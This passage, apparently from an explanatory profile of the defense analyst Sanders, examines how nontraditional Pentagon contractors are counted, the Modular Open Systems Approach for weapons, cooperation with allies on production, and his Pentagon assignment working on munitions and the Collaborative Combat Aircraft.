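- The vendor won through sealed bids, or won a firm-fixed-price contract with enough competition that the DoD did not need its cost data.
- The contract was worth less than $2 million.
- The vendor was consistently a small business or had no contract above $7.5 million.
- A rarer exemption applied, such as the one for foreign governments.

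If none applied, the team assumed that the order included the clause. They classified a vendor as traditional for the whole fiscal year if any of its contracts included it. Under this method, nontraditional contractors received $94.7 billion in fiscal year 2023, about 21 percent of contract obligations. That was less than in either of the two previous years, when Covid-19 purchases inflated the totals, but 9.3 percent more than in 2020.

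Larch Optics, an invented camera maker too large to count as a small business, shows how the classification works. In fiscal year 2023, it sells the DoD $30 million of standard cameras under commercial procedures and wins a $9 million fixed-price contract for lenses against two rivals. FPDS lists both contracts as exempt. The Army also negotiates a $12 million order for a custom sensor with Larch alone, under an existing contract. The cost accounting field for that order is blank. The sensor is not a commercial product, Larch faced no competition, and both the order and the company are too large for the remaining exemptions. The team would therefore infer that the cost accounting standards apply to the order, and because of it would count all $51 million of Larch's sales as traditional.

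The legal classification would probably be different. Under *Part 9903* of the federal contracting rules, full coverage begins when a business unit receives a single covered award of $50 million, or received that much in covered awards during its previous accounting period. Below that threshold, a firm can choose "modified" coverage, which applies only four of the standards. Larch's $12 million order is well below the threshold, so Larch would still be nontraditional by law if it chose modified coverage. The team's estimate is too low in cases like this.

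The estimate can also be too high. Suppose that Larch never receives the sensor order but has a $60 million subcontract with a missile maker, subject to full coverage. That subcontract would legally disqualify Larch from nontraditional status. But the team's FPDS data cover only prime contracts, so the team would see $39 million of exempt sales and count Larch as nontraditional. Sanders and colleagues did not estimate the size of either error, so the $94.7 billion could be too high or too low.

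The change since 2020 is more reliable than the longer trend. When labels were missing, the team applied the rules that took effect in August 2018 to every year. Regulators raise some of the dollar thresholds over time, so this probably exempts too many contracts from before 2018 and makes the earlier totals too high. The apparent decline from a peak of $104.1 billion in fiscal year 2012 may be partly due to the method. The team also found many contracts that FPDS marked as exempt for no reason they could identify. Most belonged to firms already classified as traditional, which limited the effect on the results, but the team called the number "troubling".

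A more basic problem is that a "nontraditional" contractor need not be new or commercial. Small businesses are exempt from the standards, and they received $81.3 billion in fiscal year 2022, so a large part of the nontraditional total probably went to ordinary small contractors. Some very large companies qualify too. In The Government Contractor's *A Field Guide To NDC Status* (2026), the lawyers Alex Major and Franklin Turner note that foreign companies can be subject to only two of the standards. A foreign arms manufacturer with decades of Pentagon sales is therefore nontraditional by law. They also argue that the test applies to each legal entity separately, so a company's subsidiaries can differ in status. Major and Turner advise contractors who would benefit from a broad reading, but the rules support them on foreign companies.

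A defense law of December 2025 made nontraditional status much more valuable by exempting nontraditional contractors from several demanding requirements, including certified cost data. The same law moved the boundary of that status by directing regulators to double the threshold for full coverage to $100 million and raise the threshold for any coverage of a contract to $35 million, according to Inside Government Contracts' *FY26 NDAA Aims to Raise the Dollar Thresholds* (2025). A 2026 final rule in the Federal Register adopted the $100 million figure, although in August 2026 eCFR's *CAS applicability* still showed the exemptions as they stood in 2018. With a $35 million threshold, Larch's sensor order would no longer count against the company, and all of its sales would move to the nontraditional column without any change in its business. A future rise in the estimate could come entirely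 from cases like this.

### A different picture from major weapons programs

Gregory C. Allen, who directs a technology center at CSIS, and Doug Berenson, a partner at the consulting firm Oliver Wyman, were much more pessimistic in CSIS's *Why Is the U.S. Defense Industrial Base So Isolated*. They used a dataset by the consultant Martin Bollinger that identifies the prime contractors on the DoD's major weapons programs since 1977 and sorts them by line of business. Firms with little or no commercial business held 61 percent of these programs by value in 2024, up from 6 percent in 1989. The 2024 share rises to 86 percent if it includes firms whose only commercial business is in aerospace, such as Boeing.

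That leaves 14 percent for companies with wider commercial interests, compared with the 21 percent that Sanders and colleagues estimated for nontraditional contractors. The two figures are not directly comparable because Allen and Berenson covered only the largest weapons programs, while Sanders's team covered all unclassified prime contracts, including those for office supplies, construction and medicine. Small firms and commercial sellers have a much better chance in those markets than in the submarine market. The DoD could therefore spend more with nontraditional contractors every year without giving any of them a major weapons program.

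The studies also define an outsider differently. Allen and Berenson looked at what else a company sells, while Sanders's team looked at which accounting rules apply to its contracts. Allen told DefenseScoop, in *Data highlights US defense industry's modern separation from the broader economy*, that the latest wave of venture capital was going to firms such as Anduril and Shield AI, which aim to become the next generation of defense specialists. Such a start-up could count as nontraditional in Sanders's estimate for years, as long as its contracts stayed exempt from the accounting standards, but Allen and Berenson would class it as a defense specialist from its first major program.

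## Open weapon designs, allied production and the move to the Pentagon, 2021 to 2026

Sanders could use contract records to measure how often the DoD had only one bidder. From 2021 he also worked on a possible remedy, a way of designing weapons called the Modular Open Systems Approach (MOSA). Weapons designed this way are made of modules that connect through published interfaces, so one supplier's part can replace another's.

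### A missile with a replaceable part

Acquisition officials use the term "vendor lock" for the DoD's dependence on a company that owns the design of the connections between a weapon's parts. For example, the company that assembles a guided missile might own the design of the connection between the guidance unit and the other two modules, the rocket motor and the warhead. If another firm invents a guidance unit that copes better with jamming, the DoD cannot simply buy it and install it. It must pay the assembler to adapt the missile, and the assembler would rather sell its own unit.

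With MOSA, the government would publish the details of the connection, such as the shape of the plug, the voltage and the message format. Any approved firm could then build a unit to fit. The DoD could hold a new competition for each batch without knowing how the winner makes its unit, and could improve the guidance without redesigning the motor. Sanders later illustrated this with a light bulb, an example from a Navy guidebook. The buyer has to know the socket and the voltage, but not how the factory makes the filament.

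USB devices and Android phones work on the same principle. In the defense authorization act for 2017, Congress required major weapons programs to use open interfaces under a modular open systems approach (MOSA), but only as far as practicable.

In *Readiness for Open Systems*, a 2021 CSIS brief, Sanders and Alexander Holderness argued that open interfaces let more firms compete and let the DoD replace electronics and software as soon as better versions appear. One of their examples was the Navy's Aegis combat system, which got faster upgrades after it moved to an open design and commercial computing hardware. Sanders and Holderness credited Leah Matchett, a former contract researcher in the group, with much of the theory.

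### Why companies hesitate

The theory starts from a coordination problem. An open standard is worth little to a company unless other companies build to it and the government keeps buying weapons that use it. Sanders and Holderness compared this to a stag hunt, a standard model in game theory. Hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to chase a rabbit, which guarantees a smaller meal and may let the stag escape. In weapons buying, the rabbit might be a cheaper proposal that the DoD accepts even though it is not really open.

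The problem gets worse as more parties become involved, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a company earns 10 from an open design if every partner it depends on follows through, and nothing otherwise. A proprietary design earns it 4 for certain. With one partner that has an 80 percent chance of following through, the open design is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average, so the company should choose it. With five such partners, each deciding independently, the chance that all follow through is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. The open design is then worth only about 3.3 on average, so the company should keep its proprietary one.

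The brief therefore assessed the DoD's readiness by whether companies had reason to trust the department. The seven measures include steady funding, a workforce that understands open systems, and contracts that do not depend on large profits from later maintenance.

A contractor might resist MOSA mainly to protect its profits from upgrades and repairs. In *Open for Business*, Sanders, Matchett and colleagues (2022) explained that large contractors earn a significant part of their revenue from this work after a weapon enters service, and that often only they can do it. A company may bid low for the original contract because it expects that income. MOSA makes the income less certain because the DoD could give the upgrades to another company.

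The team held 16 interviews of about an hour each, covering 10 vendors, and collected 63 completed survey responses to find out what companies thought. Much of the discussion concerned Future Vertical Lift, the Army's program for new helicopters and tiltrotor aircraft. The team found enough support in industry for MOSA to succeed, but also enough reluctance to undermine it if the government chose badly or lost interest. People in the same company sometimes disagreed.

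The sample favored existing defense contractors. Most respondents came from an Army-oriented industry consortium, only three called their organization a new entrant, and the Army reviewed the interview list to make sure its regular suppliers could take part. The study is therefore good evidence of established contractors' fears, but much weaker evidence that MOSA would attract new ones.

Sanders and his co-authors suggested several ways for a company to make money without vendor lock. It could sell the same module to many programs, which even some skeptics found attractive. The government could guarantee a minimum order to a firm that brings in expensive commercial technology, or pay a continuing license fee for software that the firm keeps updating. A more experimental idea was to pay the developer of an open interface a royalty each time another company's product successfully connects to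 it. Respondents to a follow-up survey liked royalties and similar licenses, but the paper gives no example of a weapons program that had tried them.

### Cost, ownership and a long record of partial adoption

Open designs cost more at the start because engineers have to define and test the interfaces before anyone can benefit from them. Sanders and Holderness acknowledged that much of this expense falls on whichever program goes first. A program manager with a fixed budget has little reason to pay for savings that will go to another program ten years later. They proposed making more of these decisions above the program level, as Army aviation did by requiring higher approval for spending related to MOSA. One participant in their workshop wanted programs to justify any decision not to use an existing standard.

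*Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2025), a later report by Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that programs often cited short-term costs as an obstacle, but the DoD had not analyzed whether those costs outweighed the possible long-term benefits. The lack of analysis weakens the objection, but it also leaves Sanders with little proof of savings. His case rests mainly on commercial products and a few military examples, not on a comparison of what open and closed weapons cost over their lifetimes.

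Intellectual property was the top concern for a plurality of the vendors in the 2022 study. Many complained that the government "wants it all", including designs that a company had developed with its own money. Vendors with commercial products also worried that export controls might stop them from selling a product once they had adapted it for the military.

Sanders and colleagues replied that the government needs firm rights to a module's interfaces but can be flexible about what is inside the module, which they called a "grey box". The DoD must know enough about a module to connect it, but has less need to own its design because it can replace the module if the vendor becomes too expensive or stops improving it.

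The reply is weaker when the modules are smaller. An Army electronics standard, for example, would split a box containing a radio and an antenna into hardware cards and a shared antenna. A company that sells the whole box to commercial customers might not want to break it up for the Army, and information that used to stay inside the box would have to pass between competitors' products. But smaller modules could give a specialist antenna maker its first chance to compete. The paper did not settle how far to divide a weapon, a question Sanders and Holderness had also left open a year earlier.

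Open systems have been a Pentagon goal since at least 1994, and GAO criticized slow progress in 2013. Sanders and Holderness wrote that officials and vendors both have reason to describe a program as MOSA whether or not it is open. They wanted the DoD to test the claim, for instance by timing how long a contractor takes to install another firm's module. One workshop participant said the necessary policy was "If you don't conform, we don't buy." Sanders and Holderness agreed but thought it harder than it sounds, because the DoD would sometimes have to turn down a cheaper or faster offer.

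By January 2025, GAO had found that 14 of the 20 programs it reviewed reported using MOSA to at least some extent. Because the programs reported their own use, and "some extent" could mean as little as a single open connection, the figure does not resolve the doubt that Sanders and Holderness had raised.

### Allies as suppliers

Japanese and Australian firms can build parts to a published interface, just as American firms can. Sanders and Audrey Aldisert, a CSIS research associate, developed this point in *Burden Sharing via Modular Open Systems Approaches*, a CSIS commentary published on December 10, 2024. They argued that the United States could not expand weapons production enough by itself, and that open designs would let each ally specialize instead of duplicating the others' factories.

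MOSA could also make weapons easier to export. If the most sensitive technology in a missile sits in one module, the United States can replace that module with a less sensitive one before selling the missile abroad. Sanders and Aldisert also gave the example of American and Japanese drones that share an airframe but use different engines, because the two countries need different ranges and payloads.

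Sanders and Aldisert's main case study was the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), an uncrewed fighter that the US Air Force is developing to accompany crewed jets. The Air Force wanted three companies to compete in the program's first phase but expected to afford only two. It planned to include allies in the second phase, and Sanders and Aldisert suggested that foreign money could keep more competitors in that phase. Much of their evidence came from interviews with Air Force officials, who had an interest in attracting foreign partners. The Air Force's acquisition chief was Andrew Hunter, Sanders's former director at CSIS.

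Secrecy is a serious obstacle because foreign firms cannot build to standards they are not allowed to read. Japanese companies told CSIS researchers that the United States classified too much, and even those with experience of open designs saw little connection between MOSA and joint projects. By April 2026, according to Sanders, the Air Force had produced an unclassified version of one of its main aircraft architectures and released its standard for guided weapons to selected partners.

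Sanders also co-wrote *Enhancing Defense Industrial Cooperation Between Australia and the United States* (2025), published on March 3, as the fourth of seven authors led by Cynthia Cook. The team interviewed 9 large American contractors and 19 Australian companies, and held workshops in Canberra and Washington. CSIS (2025) named the Australian Department of Defence as the project's sponsor.

The researchers found that export rules were only part of the problem. American firms often prefer to buy from other American firms, so Australian firms set up US subsidiaries. One Australian manufacturer's products went to its American subsidiary, then to a large US contractor, then back to the Australian government. In a shorter version of the study, Cook, Carroll and Buda (2025) described an Australian company that waited an extra eight months for payment because a US defense innovation office did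 not understand international bank transfers.

On MOSA, the report recommends that the two governments set standards jointly and use open designs so that Australian firms can compete for parts of existing systems. It also recommends using flexible OTA agreements, which Sanders had tracked in the contract records, for joint purchases with Australia and Britain. Sanders researches both subjects, but the report does not identify who wrote which part. Only one of the 19 Australian companies had decided against pursuing American business, so the study offers more evidence about the difficulties of firms that persevered than about firms that stayed away.

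### On loan to the Pentagon

By April 2026 Sanders was a senior policy analyst in the Joint Production Accelerator Cell (JPAC), where he worked on increasing munitions production, partly through production shared with allies. William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's acquisition chief, established JPAC in a memo of March 10, 2023, cited in Tracey's public records request *Joint Production Acceleration Cell* (2023). JPAC is part of the office of the undersecretary for acquisition and sustainment. Its task is to build lasting capacity to produce important weapons and to increase output quickly when needed, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOD Establishes Policy for Joint Production Accelerator Cell*.

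Sanders is at the Pentagon on a detail, a temporary assignment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. The act lets federal agencies borrow people from universities, state governments and some nonprofit organizations. A person on detail remains an employee of the home institution, which is why Sanders's 2026 biography lists both his Pentagon job and his position as a senior fellow at CSIS. Ho, Martin and O'Connell (2024) described such assignments as an important way for agencies to fill gaps in expertise.

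The biography gives no start date for the detail. The December 2024 commentary lists him as deputy director and senior fellow and doesn't mention the Pentagon. CSIS's page for *Enhancing Defense Industrial Cooperation Between Australia and the United States* now lists him as a former deputy director, as does a republished copy of the report. The biography of Cook in that copy still has her running DIIG, a name that CSIS dropped in July 2025, so he had probably given up the deputy post by that summer. The detail may have begun at the same time, but the only firm limits are December 10, 2024, and April 30, 2026, when his paper came out.

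### *Architecting Affordable Mass*

In *Architecting Affordable Mass* (2026), Sanders asked whether MOSA could help the United States make more guided weapons, faster. Affordable mass means fielding large numbers of cheaper weapons that companies can produce quickly, alongside a smaller number of the most advanced ones. Sanders illustrated the need with a general's memories of the 1999 Kosovo war. At first the Air Force had missiles that could hit a target the size of a projector. A few weeks later it had only weapons that could hit something the size of the projector screen, and then only unguided bombs that might hit the room.

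He interviewed at least 18 current and former government acquisition staff. An appendix mentions only six guided conversations, but it describes the project as ongoing, so that count may be older. The programs he studied included cheap cruise missiles, attack drones, the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) and some of the most advanced missiles. He grouped his findings into seven tools and rated how each might affect normal production and a rapid wartime increase.

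| Tool | Normal production | Wartime surge |
|---|---|---|
| Competition for individual modules | Clear benefit | Benefit with risks |
| Reuse of parts across programs | Benefit with risks | Depends on circumstances |
| Opening part of a weapon already in service | Benefit with risks | Benefit with risks |
| Simpler modules that are easier to make and approve | Clear benefit | Benefit with risks |
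| Shared markets that sustain several module makers | Benefit with risks | Clear benefit |
| Several competing makers of the whole weapon | Benefit with risks | Depends on circumstances |
| Options to have other factories make the weapon | Benefit with risks | Clear benefit |

None of the tools has a clear benefit in both columns. For example, competition for modules gives the DoD another supplier when one falls behind, but it also pushes companies to cut costs, including the spare factory space the DoD would want in a war.

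The last tool goes well beyond ordinary MOSA. A published interface lets another company design a part that fits, but that company must still develop it and get it approved. With a license and full manufacturing instructions, a second factory could make the original part. Companies usually guard those instructions closely. Sanders suggested that the DoD ask for them, and for open interfaces on existing missiles, when it negotiates the steady orders that munitions makers want. Few munitions makers had such commitments in 2023, so this could be a strong offer.

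Some of the cases are also warnings. The designers of the Air Force's guided-weapon standard began with fairly rigid rules, then relaxed them so that more programs would adopt it. They standardized the content of messages between modules but left many hardware choices to each program, so two missiles can both follow the standard and still be unable to share a part. The Army had trouble applying MOSA inside small drones and was considering open connections only between the drone and its controls or launcher. The Littoral Combat Ship, which the Navy bought in two competing designs with modular equipment, had serious production problems and came to an early end.

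The ratings are Sanders's judgments, and he labeled them "theorized". Production was usually a secondary concern for the programs he studied, most of which had not yet had to produce in large numbers. Cheap missiles also fly slower and tolerate a narrower range of temperatures than advanced ones, which makes them easier both to build and to divide into modules. If a modular missile is quick to produce, the reason may therefore be its modest performance rather than its modularity. Sanders listed this among the questions for JPAC to study next, asking what makes these weapons cheaper besides being only 80 to 90 percent as effective.

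The paper presents Sanders's own views, which a disclaimer on its cover distinguishes from the official policy of the Navy, the DoD and the government. It is still close to his official work, since it describes research that JPAC will do, and his slides for the May 2026 symposium list JPAC as their controlling office.

His general argument already had support in the department. The 2026 Breaking Defense opinion article *Multi-sourcing, MOSA, and producibility form next-level defense acquisition reform* urged the Pentagon to stop buying proprietary products as it carried out the November 2025 acquisition strategy.

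### Autonomy and software

Sanders has written about AI mainly as something the DoD buys. The CCA's airframe, its mission equipment and the autonomy software that flies it are designed as separate modules. In their 2024 commentary, Sanders and Aldisert described a government architecture with common interfaces that let several vendors compete to supply the autonomy software. The Air Force could then replace the software without replacing the aircraft, and an ally could write its own. A slide in *Collaborative Combat Aircraft*, a 2026 presentation by the Air Force's acquisition center, AFLCMC, describes the policy as "Software sold separately".

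An official told Sanders and Aldisert that some coalition military would always need custody of a CCA, but that it need not be the American one. Common interfaces could let the United States hand an aircraft to an ally during a mission and take it back later. They presented this as a way for allied forces to work together, and did not discuss how much the software should decide by itself.

In 2026 Sanders called the first phase of the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) program a notable success for its open architecture because it went from contract through development in 14 months. He also noted how quickly the manufacturers had set up production sites in Europe. It is less certain that the aircraft will be cheap. DefenseScoop's *Air Force CCA program still faces cost, bureaucratic hurdles despite positive movement* gave an official estimate of $25 million to $30 million each, about a third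 of the price of an F-35, so a fleet of 1,000 would cost $25 billion to $30 billion. The article covers a separate CSIS report on the program that Gregory C. Allen, not Sanders, co-wrote. Sanders does not appear to have taken a public position on AI safety or AI governance.
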